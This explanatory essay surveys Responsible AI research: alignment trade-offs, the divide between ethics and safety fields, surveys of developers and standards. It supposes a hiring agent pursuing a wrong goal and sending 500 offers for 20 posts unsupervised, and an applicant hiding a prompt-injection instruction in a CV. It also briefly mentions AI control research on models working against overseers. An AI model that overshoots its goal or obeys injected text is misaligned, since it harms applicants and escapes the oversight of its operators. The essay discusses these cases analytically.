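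On average, the models became 31% better at recognising immoral actions, but their stereotypical bias rose by 150%, their truthfulness fell by 25% and their leakage of private information rose by 12%. Toxic language hardly changed. All of these are relative changes. To test privacy, the researchers told a model personal information, asked it to keep the information secret, and then asked for it.

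Part of this pattern may come from the models answering "yes" more often. To measure bias, Li and colleagues asked the models whether they agreed with 1,152 stereotyped statements, and the share of "yes" answers rose from under 40% to over 80%. They suggest that training for helpfulness had made the models more likely to agree with users. To test ethics, they asked whether each of 983 wrong actions was against human morality, so "yes" was always the right answer. A model that only became more likely to say "yes" would therefore have improved on ethics and got worse on bias.

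The study is weak evidence about current commercial models because its models were small even for 2024 and its dataset was not designed to teach privacy or reduce stereotypes. Its more lasting lesson is that training a model to improve on some qualities does not guarantee that it will improve on others.

Later experiments that targeted particular concerns still found side effects. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three models with seven or eight billion parameters to avoid gender bias, then tested them for bias on nine characteristics, including age, religion and disability. The test, BBQ, has 58,492 multiple-choice questions, half of which have a context too vague to justify an answer. One question describes a male and a female preschool teacher and asks which is good at the job, and the right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell.

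The models improved on most characteristics overall. On the vague questions, however, all three became significantly worse on physical appearance, and there were also declines for sexual orientation and disability. A team that looked only at the combined score would have missed these declines, just as it would miss the smaller group in the 97% example.

In *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization*, Yang, Liu and Li (2026) tried to teach models privacy through examples, without the formal guarantee of differential privacy. They invented 100 private identifiers and added pairs of answers to the training data, in which the preferred answer kept an identifier secret and the other revealed it. Afterwards the models were less likely to complete the identifiers, but the test used the same identifiers as the training data, so it does not show that the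 models would protect anything else. An attack that tried to tell which examples the larger model had trained on also became less successful overall. Its score fell from 0.80 to about 0.6, where 0.5 is guessing, though the improvement did not hold for every kind of example.

As the amount of privacy data rose, the smaller model's accuracy at telling the harmless answer from the harmful one fell steadily from 46% to 43%. The larger model's accuracy dipped slightly and then rose to 49%, with wide variation between runs. All these figures are below the 50% expected from guessing, so they are a poor basis for any general claim that privacy reduces safety. Yang and colleagues present the method as a way to study such trade-offs, not as a defence. Unlike Chouldechova's result, which holds for any software that meets its conditions, this kind of trade-off may disappear with a different model or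 better training data, so a team has to measure it again after each change.

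## How ethics, alignment, safety and security researchers use the term

Researchers in AI ethics, alignment, safety and security all study problems that companies group under Responsible AI, but they use the phrase differently. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, use it as an umbrella term for both AI ethics and AI safety. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, sorted papers by keyword and treated "responsible AI" as an ethics keyword. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, call safety and security central to discussions of responsible AI development.

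### One incident in four fields

Suppose an employer replaces its CV-scoring software with an AI agent that handles hiring from reading CVs to sending job offers, and the agent sends 500 offers for 20 posts. Ethics, alignment, safety and security researchers would each investigate this differently.

| Field | The failure | Evidence | Remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics | People gave up other jobs for posts that did not exist, and nobody answers for it | Interviews with applicants and an audit of who lost most | Compensation, a named person in charge, and a say for applicants in whether to use the agent |
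| Alignment | The manager wanted 20 good hires, but the agent pursued as many acceptances as possible | Tests that compare what the agent does with what the manager meant | A better objective, or training on people's feedback |
| AI safety | The agent acted on a wrong goal all night and nobody stopped it | Tests of what it can do unsupervised, and forecasts for more capable agents | Limits on its actions, monitoring and a reliable off switch |
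| Security | None, unless somebody planted an instruction in a CV | System logs and simulated attacks | Filters on incoming text and limits on access |

The alignment and safety rows overlap because alignment is usually considered part of AI safety. According to Roytburg and Miller, safety researchers often trace a failure to a wrongly specified objective, while ethics researchers trace it to people and technology together repeating old inequities. An ethics researcher is therefore the most likely of the four to ask why the employer let an agent hire people at all.

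The fields also test systems differently. Safety researchers rely on red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers and try to make the system fail. Ethics researchers audit a system together with the people who use it. An agent could pass either test and fail the other, so Roytburg and Miller propose shared benchmarks. One benchmark might require a model both to resist prompts designed to make it break its rules and to meet a fairness criterion.

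Andrus, Dean and colleagues (2021), in *AI Development for the Public Interest*, trace such differences to the danger each group of researchers originally feared. AI safety grew out of a fear of human extinction, so its researchers forecast what future systems will be able to do and study how to give them the right goals. Research on fairness in machine learning grew out of concern about inequality. A third group, from robotics and control engineering, worried about accidents. For a self-driving car that changes lanes, this group might plan around how other drivers usually behave and add a fallback in case one does something unexpected. A "safety researcher" can therefore be someone who studies lane changes or whether AI could end human life.

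### Whose goals an aligned system follows

Alignment is partly technical and partly human-centred. The technical part is making a system do what its users intend, which may differ from what they specified. As Andrus and colleagues explain, people struggle to spell out everything that matters to them. One technique, inverse reinforcement learning, infers a goal from a person's behaviour. If the hiring agent had records of managers who stopped making offers once they had filled every post, it could infer that they did not value further acceptances.

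An engineer can measure success at this by giving the agent a hundred instructions, asking the manager each time whether the result was what she meant, and counting the failures. People with different values could agree on the count.

Ethics researchers would not necessarily agree that the manager's goals were good. If she wants to avoid hiring anyone likely to join a union, a well-aligned agent will do this more effectively than a badly aligned one. They therefore ask whose values the objective represents, which nobody can determine by testing the agent.

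Combining everyone's preferences does not avoid the problem. Suppose a manager, a union and a group of applicants each rank three ways to choose among qualified people.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | Test score | Experience | Lottery |
| Union | Experience | Lottery | Test score |
| Applicants | Lottery | Test score | Experience |

Test scores beat experience by two votes to one, experience beats a lottery by two to one, and a lottery beats test scores by two to one. Majority voting therefore gives the agent no goal, a problem the Marquis de Condorcet described in the 18th century. The designer could use another voting rule, such as giving the manager a casting vote, but somebody would have to justify that rule to the union and the applicants.

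### Accidents and attackers

Lin and colleagues separate safety from security by intent. They define a safe system as one that avoids causing unintended harm, and a secure system as one that withstands deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations.

If the only danger is noise on the line, Alice can add a checksum, a short number she calculates from the message with a public formula. Bob repeats the calculation, and if his number differs, he knows the message changed on the way. A 32-bit checksum misses only about one in four billion randomly garbled messages. But it offers no protection against Eve, who can alter the message, recalculate the checksum and send both. To stop her, Alice needs a message authentication code, which also depends on a secret key she shares with Bob.

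The hiring agent faces both dangers. A bad scan might turn "2019" into "2079", and a rule that sends implausible dates to a recruiter would catch most such errors. An applicant might instead use prompt injection, hiding an instruction in his CV that tells the agent to offer him the job. He can get past the date rule by using plausible dates, and he can reword the instruction until it works. An engineer can use past records to estimate how often scans go wrong, but they are less reliable for predicting attacks, because an attacker who finds a CV that works can send it again.

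A security failure can lead to a safety failure, as in Lin and colleagues' example of an attacker who takes control of a self-driving car and causes a crash. A safety flaw can also lead to a security failure, because attackers can exploit an agent that follows instructions too readily. Fixing one weakness may create another, so the work is ongoing.

Researchers disagree about what counts as AI safety. Lin and colleagues treat harmful bias as a safety problem, which brings much of AI ethics under safety. The *International AI Safety Report* of 2025, which they cite, also counts malicious use as a safety risk. Roytburg and Miller set their software to exclude papers on traditional cybersecurity, although their safety keywords include "prompt injection".

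Defining the boundary by intent also leaves some harms outside both safety and security. If an employer sets its hiring agent to reject everyone over 50, the harm is intended, so it is not a safety failure under these definitions. It is not a security failure either, because nobody has attacked the system. AI ethics covers this case more clearly, since it deals with who must answer for the decision. Research on AI control, a branch of AI safety that prepares for models that might work against their overseers, raises a different difficulty, because researchers have to plan for an opponent much as security engineers do, even though no outsider is attacking.

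### How much the two literatures discuss each other

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined whether AI ethics and AI safety researchers engage with each other's arguments in their papers. They collected 3,555 papers up to July 2025. The 1,775 ethics papers were all those published since 2018 at the two main AI ethics conferences. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, so the 1,780 safety papers came from an earlier collection and from 35 labs and individual researchers, and some had not been peer reviewed.

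OpenAI's language model GPT-6 Luna gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4. On engagement, a paper scored 1 if it never addressed the other field, 2 if it mentioned that field in passing, 3 if it discussed that field's positions, and 4 if those positions were its central topic. On integration, a paper scored 1 if it stayed within its own field's view of a problem or treated the other field only as an opponent, and 4 if it built a joint approach. The researchers counted scores of 3 and 4 as high and sorted the papers into four groups by whether they scored high or low on each scale. They left out 19 papers whose full text was not available online.

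| Group | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 95.4% |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 2.0% |
| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.7% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 0.9% |

The paper describes disengagement as a deliberate refusal to address the tensions between the fields, but low scores cannot show that it is deliberate. A paper on blurred photographs would count as disengaged whether its author disliked AI ethics or had no reason to mention it. There is also no figure from other neighbouring fields to compare with 95.4%. About 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers did refer to the other field, usually briefly.

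Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to confront the other field (1.5% versus 0.3%), though only 26 ethics papers and six safety papers did so. Safety papers were nearly twice as likely as ethics papers to be in the bridging group (2.1% versus 1.2%).

The fields share more topics than these scores suggest. One of the two researchers sorted the papers by the risks and remedies in their titles and abstracts, and found considerable overlap on transparency and governance. On transparency, ethics papers discussed explanations that were missing, unsuitable or useless to the people affected, while safety papers focused on how models work internally. On governance, ethics papers were mostly about liability and accountability, and safety papers were mostly about keeping systems robust and reliable throughout their use. Both fields also studied the effects of data changing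 over time, which ethics papers examined because it may reduce fairness and safety papers because it may reduce performance.

Papers that engaged closely with the other field were mostly about values and governance. About 31% dealt with moral reasoning, compared with 10% of disengaged papers. Many also dealt with reward modelling, which trains a system to predict what people prefer. The bridging papers often applied such safety methods to an ethical question, such as whose values a system should follow. The confrontational papers disputed whether anyone can combine contested values into a single target. None of the 91 papers in these two groups dealt with robustness against attacks and similar problems, although 20% of the disengaged papers did. Safety researchers therefore work on both human-centred and technical concerns, so the division between those concerns is different from the division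 between ethics and safety.

### The language model as judge

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores by rating papers themselves. They rated all 172 papers that the model had first placed outside the disengaged group and 100 chosen at random from inside it. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect, was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration.

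Where the scores differed, the researchers read the model's reasons and changed their own ratings if convinced, which raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62. These higher figures are weaker evidence of the model's accuracy than they seem, because its reasons had by then influenced the people checking it. The researchers later used another model to sort the arguments in the 163 engaged papers into themes, and did not compare the results with independent human ratings.

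The main result could hold despite quite a large error. Even if the model had classed the 100 disengaged papers correctly, it could have wrongly classed about 3% of the rest as disengaged, or roughly 100 papers. Correcting these errors would lower the 95.4% only to about 92.5%, but it would raise the number of papers in the other three groups from 163 to more than 260, so comparisons among those groups are much less certain.

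### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller studied collaboration between researchers. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They then used a language model to remove irrelevant papers, which left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 matched only safety keywords, 2,959 matched only ethics keywords, and 609 matched both.

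The researchers then linked every pair of co-authors among the 4,564 people with at least two papers in the set. Of these links, 83.1% joined people in the same field. The share would have been about half if these people had chosen co-authors without regard to field.

The paper describes the 83.1% as collaborations between people who work exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, but this conflicts with its definitions. A purely safety author has no papers that match an ethics keyword, and a purely ethics author has none that match a safety keyword, so the two cannot have written a paper in the set together. The 17% of links between the fields must therefore involve authors with mixed records, who make up 51% of the network. Roytburg and Miller apparently assigned these people to whichever field they leaned towards.

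Their method also raises the figure, because an author's field depends on her papers and co-authors share papers. Two people who publish only with each other will always be in the same field.

Roytburg and Miller also found that connections between the fields depend on a few people and papers, but nearly all of this concentration would exist in the same network without any division between ethics and safety. The best-connected 5% of authors lay on 88.1% of the shortest chains of co-authors between a safety researcher and an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller assigned the field labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. Their abstract attributes more than 85% of the connections to 5% of papers, although the detailed results are for authors.

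Their measure of distance gives some evidence that the fields are separate. Chains of up to five links connected 16.9% of pairs with one researcher from each field, compared with 21.5% when the field labels were random. The comparison within fields is less clear. Such chains connected 23.6% of pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers, so ethics researchers were slightly harder to reach from within ethics than from safety.

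All these results depend on the keywords. "Interpretability" and "AI transparency" are on the safety list, while "transparency" is on the ethics list, so a paper that uses the phrase "AI transparency" matches both. When Roytburg and Miller tested the keywords on papers they had labelled by hand, the lists matched 91% of safety papers and 80% of ethics papers, but had false positive rates of 41% and 56%. The language model filtered out irrelevant papers well, agreeing with human judges in more than 90% of 120 checks, but the keywords still determined each paper's field.

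The instructions to the model give a paper on gender bias in hiring algorithms as an example of ethics, and a paper on protection from ordinary cyberattacks as an example to reject. Much of the work on protecting applicants' data would therefore not appear in the network.

### What the two studies can show

The two studies can give opposite results for the same person. A researcher who writes about fairness one year and robustness the next would help connect the fields in Roytburg and Miller's network, but Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would class each paper as disengaged unless it discussed the other field. This may partly explain why half the authors in the first study had mixed records, while over 95% of the papers in the second were disengaged.

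The two studies are good evidence that papers seldom take up the other field's arguments, but weaker evidence that the researchers themselves are isolated. Co-authorship does not show who reads whose work, and scores based on what a paper discusses do not show whom its authors know. Neither study covers the teams inside companies that test products, where one engineer may have to deal with both fairness and robustness. The studies also do not test whether separation causes harm, although Roytburg and Miller assume that it does.

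### The words chatbot makers use

Companies use "safety" much more often than ethical terms in their documents. Aaronson and Moreno (2025), in *Do Chatbots Walk the Talk of Responsible AI?*, counted terms related to Responsible AI in technical reports on GPT-4, Gemini 2.5 and a DeepSeek model. The table shows some of their counts, which include related word forms.

| Term | OpenAI | Google | DeepSeek | Total |
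|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 108 | 75 | 1 | 184 |
| Open | 9 | 10 | 34 | 53 |
| Alignment | 23 | 5 | 14 | 42 |
| Reliable | 11 | 1 | 3 | 15 |
| Fair | 8 | 5 | 1 | 14 |
| Privacy | 8 | 5 | 0 | 13 |
| Accountability | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Human rights | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Together, the terms made up 391 of nearly 98,000 words, or 0.4%. (The paper gives .004%, which is too low by a factor of 100.) Safety accounted for almost half of the 391. This reverses the pattern in the five academic definitions that Göllner et al. found, all of which included fairness but only two of which included safety.

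The firms' websites also used the phrase differently. Google discussed responsible AI at length. OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, xAI wrote about safety without calling it part of responsible AI. None of the four companies in the study named on its website a manager or director accountable for responsible AI.

Word counts are weak evidence of what companies do. The count for "accountability" includes "account" and "accounted", so "we accounted for noise" would add to it, and the count for "responsible" includes "responsiveness". The list of terms leaves out "bias", "discrimination" and "robust", so a report could describe many tests for racial bias without adding to any count. Aaronson and Moreno acknowledge that technical documents are not meant to explain a chatbot's responsibility, but argue that the choice of words shows what matters to a firm. Their argument is reasonable for a term as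 common as "safety". The zero for human rights is harder to interpret, because a company might have a human rights policy in another document, or no policy at all.

### The distraction argument

Some ethics researchers think that talk of distant catastrophes distracts from the harm AI already does. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in AI development. Four researchers known for an earlier critique of language models replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots on the "AI pause" letter* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They wrote that the harms of AI are "real and present" and result from the actions of people and corporations. They wanted regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

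The argument returned in September 2026, when the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX called for slower AI development. In *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, Lennard (2026) found the timing suspicious because public opposition to data centres and to AI in classrooms was growing. She argued that, whatever the executives believed, talk of extinction gave them a convenient way to avoid addressing known harms.

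Timnit Gebru, who co-wrote the 2023 statement with three others, made a related charge in Democracy Now!'s *The Real Existential Risk Is AI CEOs Avoiding Oversight* (2026). She said that executives were marketing their products as superintelligent "instead of discussing faulty, unreliable systems", and lobbying to regulate themselves to avoid liability under existing law. Part of this complaint from AI ethics is therefore about reliability, a technical concern.

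In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) criticise the argument that talk of existential risk, which they define as the risk of human extinction, distracts people from present harms. They identify four effects that people attribute to such talk. It supposedly increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates while they call for self-regulation, helps companies turn discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to legislate for future systems. The argument also needs the premise that these effects draw attention away from present harms.

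Swoboda and colleagues dispute most of this. They think ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation for the rise in investment. Executives already had money and influence, and in industries such as tobacco they used them to play down risks. California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one on catastrophic risk. Swoboda and colleagues concede there may be some trade-offs, since removing biased material from training data might do little to prevent a catastrophe. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Their political examples are also few and date from 2024 or earlier, so they cannot rule out distraction in 2026.

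*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the argument in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its present harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Everyone then rated different risks.

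The headlines about existential risk made people more likely to think that AI could cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about bias, misinformation or job losses, which stayed higher than concern about extinction. The main exception was in the second experiment, where people who had read those headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After a correction for the number of tests, the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment.

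People who work on existential risk have welcomed this result. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, accepts that one concern sometimes displaces another but argues that people should generally assume claims of displacement are false. Huw Price, a former academic director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, had already asked in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) why people should not care about both kinds of risk, since responsible regulation has to deal with both.

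The experiments measured opinion just after people had read a few headlines, while much of the distraction argument concerns money and political attention. Even if people can worry about two problems at once, a research council cannot spend the same grant on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, similarly accepts that the experiments count against a simple version of the argument about individuals, but considers the effect on institutions' agendas, funding and regulation an open question.

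The work involved also affects how much the two concerns compete. An employer with one tester and one week may have to choose between checking how its hiring agent treats older applicants and checking whether the agent can exceed its permissions. A complete log of the agent's actions would help with both checks.

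## Why engineers often prefer a narrower technical definition

Engineers often prefer a narrower definition of Responsible AI because they can test whether a system meets it. Such a definition would limit the term, at least in engineering work, to reliability, safety, robustness and perhaps transparency. A tester with one week to check a hiring agent, for example, needs to know when she has finished. She can try 1,000 times to make the agent exceed its permissions and report how often she succeeded, but she has no such test for whether the agent is responsible in the broader sense.

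Engineers often prefer a narrower technical definition for practical reasons. They can write tests for technical concerns and already have methods for addressing them. One team can be responsible for each requirement, and an outside body can certify the result. Many AI systems also make no decisions about people. For example, a model that detects cracks in metal parts doesn't assess applicants, so the question of treating them fairly doesn't arise.

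### Principles as quality attributes

Software engineers distinguish functional requirements from quality attributes. A functional requirement is something the system must do, such as send a disputed rejection to a reviewer. A quality attribute, also called a non-functional requirement, describes how well the system works, such as how rarely it crashes. To achieve a quality attribute, engineers set a target, pick a design that has met similar targets before, and test the result.

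Lu, Zhu and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, argued in *Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (2021) that several ethical principles can be treated as software qualities. Security, reliability and safety are the easiest cases, because dependability researchers have studied them for decades and engineers can reuse proven designs. Privacy was not on the standard list of software qualities at the time, but data protection law had made it a common requirement. They also included fairness, for which companies such as IBM and Microsoft had published toolkits.

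A year later, *Towards a Roadmap on Software Engineering for Responsible AI* (Lu, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) sorted seven principles into two groups. The examples in the last column apply this scheme to the hiring software.

| Type of requirement | Principles | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quality attribute | Privacy; safety and security; fairness; human values | Shortlist older and younger applicants at rates within two percentage points |
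| Function | Transparency and explainability; human control; accountability | Give applicants a button that sends a rejection to a reviewer |

These groups do not match the division between human-centred and technical concerns. The first includes fairness and privacy as well as safety, and the second includes both transparency and accountability. The quality-attribute argument therefore supports testable requirements, but not leaving fairness out of engineering work. Excluding fairness would require a further argument, for example that choosing the measure of fairness is a manager's job.

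The second group is less convincing. The roadmap would meet the principle of accountability with a function that traces who was responsible for each phase of a system's life, but someone would still have to act on its records. How to classify human values is also unsettled. Lu and her co-authors treated them as functional requirements in 2021 and as a quality attribute in 2022, while acknowledging that attempts to build them into software had covered only a small subset.

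### The objection that broad principles are hard to apply

The usual complaint about broad principles is that a developer can agree with all of them and still not know what to do. Sanderson, Lu and colleagues (2022) write in *Towards Implementing Responsible AI* that such principles "do not provide tangible advice" on how to develop responsible systems. Their evidence comes from interviews with 21 CSIRO scientists and engineers in early 2021. Lu and colleagues (2021) report the same interviews, so the two papers count as one piece of evidence.

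One interviewee described a project to forecast the yield of a species of grass. The project leader might present it as good for the environment, and the team would feel good about working on it, but nobody turned the environmental benefit into a requirement. An engineer could have required forecasts within 10% of the measured yield. That would have been easy to test, but an accurate forecast could also help a farmer overgraze the land.

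The interviews also suggested that teams often assessed ethical risks once and then forgot about them, which does not suit systems that keep learning from new data. When two principles conflicted, developers usually followed one and overrode the other instead of asking the people affected to help balance the two. One interviewee thought explanations were needed only until people knew the system worked.

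A narrower definition might prevent some of these failures. But the examples come from one research agency, where many of the interviewees built models for research projects. They also show only that teams had not written testable requirements for the broader principles, not that doing so is impossible.

### One requirement in a factory and in a hiring office

Suppose a factory casts metal brackets and uses a camera and an AI model to reject cracked ones. The principle is that the model should reliably do the job its owner intends, and in this application the customer's contract lets engineers turn it into a threshold. About 10,000 of every million brackets come out of the mould cracked. The contract allows about 100 cracked brackets per million, so the model may miss at most 1% of the cracked ones.

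To test the model, the engineer collects brackets that X-rays show to be cracked. If the model catches all of 299 cracked brackets, she can say with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 1%. If it misses one, she needs 473 cracked brackets in total to say the same. She also has to limit how many sound brackets it rejects, since a model that rejected everything would pass the first test.

Once the model is running, a worker puts 20 cracked brackets on the belt each shift and stops the line if the model misses two or more. While the model misses 1% of cracked brackets, the check causes a false alarm in about one shift in 60. If a dirty lens raises the miss rate to 10%, the check has a 61% chance of catching the problem in a single shift and a 94% chance within a day of three shifts.

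The hiring firm can start from the same principle, but it gets stuck at almost every later step.

| Step | Bracket inspection | Hiring software |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | Reject cracked brackets | Shortlist suitable applicants |
| Threshold | Miss at most 1%, which follows from the contract | Managers must decide how many suitable people may lose their chance |
| Test | Brackets that X-rays show to be cracked | The firm does not know which applicants are suitable |
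| Monitoring | 20 cracked brackets in every shift | Job reviews, months later, and only for the people it hired |
| Response to an alarm | Stop the line and inspect the last batch again | Reopen old applications and tell the people concerned |

Testing is the biggest problem. To show a miss rate below 1%, the firm would need about 300 suitable applicants whom nobody had preselected. If a fifth of all applicants are suitable, finding that many would mean hiring about 1,500 applicants at random and waiting to see how they did. The firm could ask experienced recruiters to judge the CVs instead, but that would measure agreement with recruiters.

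Some reliability tests work equally well for brackets and for hiring. The engineer can submit the same CV on different days, just as she can photograph the same bracket twice. The two cases differ in how closely outputs match outcomes, a distinction drawn from Lu and colleagues. An output is what the model produces, such as a score, and an outcome is whether the system brought the benefit its owner wanted. The two are nearly the same for the brackets but can differ widely for hiring, so an engineer who tests only the hiring system's output may learn little about whether it brings that benefit.

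Monitoring was weak even in the projects that Lu and her co-authors studied. Interviewees wanted to check systems continuously after release but had little guidance on how to do it. One wanted a monitor that would show when a value was approaching its limit, while the system still complied.

### Ownership, certificates and standards

One engineer can be clearly responsible for the bracket model's miss rate, because she controls the camera, the training data and the threshold. No one person can be responsible for benefiting society in the same way, and engineers may reasonably resist answering for things they can't control. One CSIRO interviewee said the team can't control whether its work still functions in ten years.

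Companies often leave it unclear who is responsible for what. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people in AI-related jobs in Ireland and the United Kingdom, and ten of them raised the need for clearer lines of responsibility. A narrow definition would help clarify who is responsible for technical work, but it might make responsibility for fairness and appeals less clear, because another department would have to take them over from engineers.

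Certification is attractive for a similar reason. A certifier needs fixed requirements and a pass mark, and the bracket model has both. Certificates are especially useful to firms that build products from other firms' components. A CSIRO interviewee compared this with full-size aviation, where the buyer of a certified part gets some sort of guarantee.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has published several relevant standards, some jointly with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). These standards are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

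| Standard | Status | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25010 | Published in 2011, new edition in 2023 | Quality attributes of software; the new edition adds safety |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Published in 2023 | Quality attributes of AI systems, including robustness and transparency |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Published in 2023 | How an organisation manages its AI |
| ISO 21448 | Published in 2022 | Hazards from road vehicles that work as designed but not well enough |

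A company can get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 for its management of AI, but the standard does not give engineers what they want from a narrow definition. The certificate covers how the organisation works, such as how it assigns roles and reviews risks. A certified factory could still have a model that misses 5% of cracks in brackets.

People in industry seem unconvinced that existing standards are enough. Of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed, 11 mentioned a lack of standards specific to trustworthy AI, three said ISO standards no longer sufficed without real-time technical assessment, and two wanted certificates to be validated quantitatively. Two also mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve what they audit. The sample is small and included no machine learning engineers, so it better reflects the views of people who have to rely on certificates than of those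 who build the models.

### The survey of Microsoft developers

*AI Where It Matters* (Choudhuri, Badea and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of figures on developers' own priorities. In July 2025 the researchers emailed a survey to 8,000 randomly chosen software developers at Microsoft, and kept 860 valid responses from the 1,193 they received. Each developer picked two or three kinds of work, such as writing code or running infrastructure, and for each chose the five principles, out of eight, that mattered most in an AI tool. Six principles came from Microsoft's own framework. The researchers added steerability, meaning that the user can redirect the tool, and goal maintenance, meaning that the tool keeps to the user's aims as they change.

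| Principle | Share of choices that included it |
|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 85% |
| Privacy and security | 77% |
| Transparency | 72% |
| Goal maintenance | 68% |
| AI accountability | 67% |
| Steerability | 67% |
| Fairness | 32% |
| Inclusiveness | 32% |

Because developers had to choose five of the eight principles, random choices would have given each principle 62.5%. Reliability is well above that level, and fairness and inclusiveness are at about half of it. Unlike a survey that lets people call everything "very important", this format forced developers to make trade-offs. But it doesn't show how close those trade-offs were, because a developer who ranked fairness sixth would have left it out, as would one who thought it irrelevant.

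In the survey, "AI accountability" meant being able to trace where the tool's output came from, so the 67% doesn't measure support for holding someone responsible for harm. "Privacy and security" combines a human-centred concern with protection against attackers, and the results don't show which of the two developers had in mind.

The researchers then estimated how the choices varied with the work. The table converts their published odds into probabilities for a developer with average experience and attitudes to AI. This developer's choices are more predictable than the whole group's, so the figures do not average out to the shares above.

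| Principle | Writing code | Design and planning | Documentation, communication and mentoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability and safety | 95% | 90% | No significant change |
| Fairness | 17% | 24% | 39% |
| Inclusiveness | 17% | 24% | 33% |

Developers were more than twice as likely to choose fairness when the work involved communicating with other people. They cared somewhat less about reliability in design work, where a wrong suggestion may still be a useful idea. One said they would tolerate errors in exchange for creativity. Privacy and security mattered most in testing, code review and security work. Fairness sometimes came up there too, because a code review is also a judgement on a colleague. One developer wanted fairness to be a measure of success for AI reviewers, since people find it hard to review code fairly.

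Choudhuri and colleagues warn readers not to treat any principle as optional. They describe the results as an "order of operations" for current tools, and add that what developers prioritise does not determine what they should prioritise. One respondent similarly said that all the principles were important but "the basics aren't even done well".

The survey also asked developers about tools they would use themselves. A developer choosing a coding assistant is like a recruiter buying hiring software, who would also want it to work before anything else. The survey gives no figures for what the same developers would choose when building software to judge job applicants. It covers only one company, though a large and varied one.

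Other surveys are less consistent. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026) identifies four that compared practitioners' priorities. Privacy came first in all four. Fairness and transparency ranked below reliability and safety in two of them and were among the higher priorities in the other two. One of the latter, a 2022 survey by Jakesch and colleagues, found that AI practitioners were more inclined than the general public to put fairness ahead of performance. Engineers in general may therefore not share the preference for a narrow definition, which seems to depend on what they are building and for whom.

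### What happens inside companies

The four surveys are a small part of the review by Deng and colleagues, which covers 161 studies published between 2019 and August 2025 of people who work on AI in industry. The review is the best available evidence on whether a narrower definition would solve the problems engineers complain about.

More than 100 of the studies support the engineers' complaint, having found existing guidance and tools too abstract for practical use. In a 2024 survey of over 1,000 senior executives in the United States and Europe, for example, companies struggled to use published guidelines that did not match the stages of building a model. Hospitals, banks and newsrooms also need different tests from one another.

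But other problems were at least as common. More than 120 studies found that people often lacked the training to do the work, and more than 120 found that companies gave it lower priority than building and releasing products. Some teams ran every fairness measure in a toolkit without understanding them, then picked some to justify the model. A narrower definition would give these teams less to learn but no more time, since a manager who allows two days for fairness tests before a launch may allow only two for robustness tests.

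The review also found progress on the concerns that a narrow definition would remove. Before about 2022, fairness testing usually depended on a motivated individual or followed a public scandal. Since 2023, studies have described regular procedures, dedicated staff, and documentation that counts towards some employees' performance targets. The law was one of the strongest motives. Engineers can evidently make human-centred concerns part of their routine work when their employer requires it. However, most of the evidence comes from interviews, and only nine of the studies included participants from Asia.

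Many employees never consider which definition to use because they assume that none applies to them. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organisation that wanted to adopt Responsible AI. Its governance team had written templates, run training and coached colleagues. In the project meetings, Responsible AI came up once, in passing. When the researchers asked a data scientist about possible concerns, the data scientist immediately said the project had none. One team filled in its templates after the work was done, to show clients that it had complied.

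Another data scientist skipped the fairness and validation sections of a template. Validation means checking that a system does its intended job, so it is as technical as any concern in Responsible AI. Her case offers some support for the narrow definition, since she might have done the validation if it had been presented as ordinary engineering, without a label she considered irrelevant. The researchers conjecture that staff had learned from news coverage to associate Responsible AI with race and gender, and so also overlooked privacy and safety. They observed only one organisation and could not record its meetings.

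Nahar and colleagues had a language model write stories of unexpected harm to show staff that a model can harm people without making decisions about them. In one, a company uses AI to schedule lift maintenance. The AI keeps postponing repairs to the accessible lift because hardly anyone uses it. The lift eventually breaks down, and the one employee who depends on it is trapped for hours.

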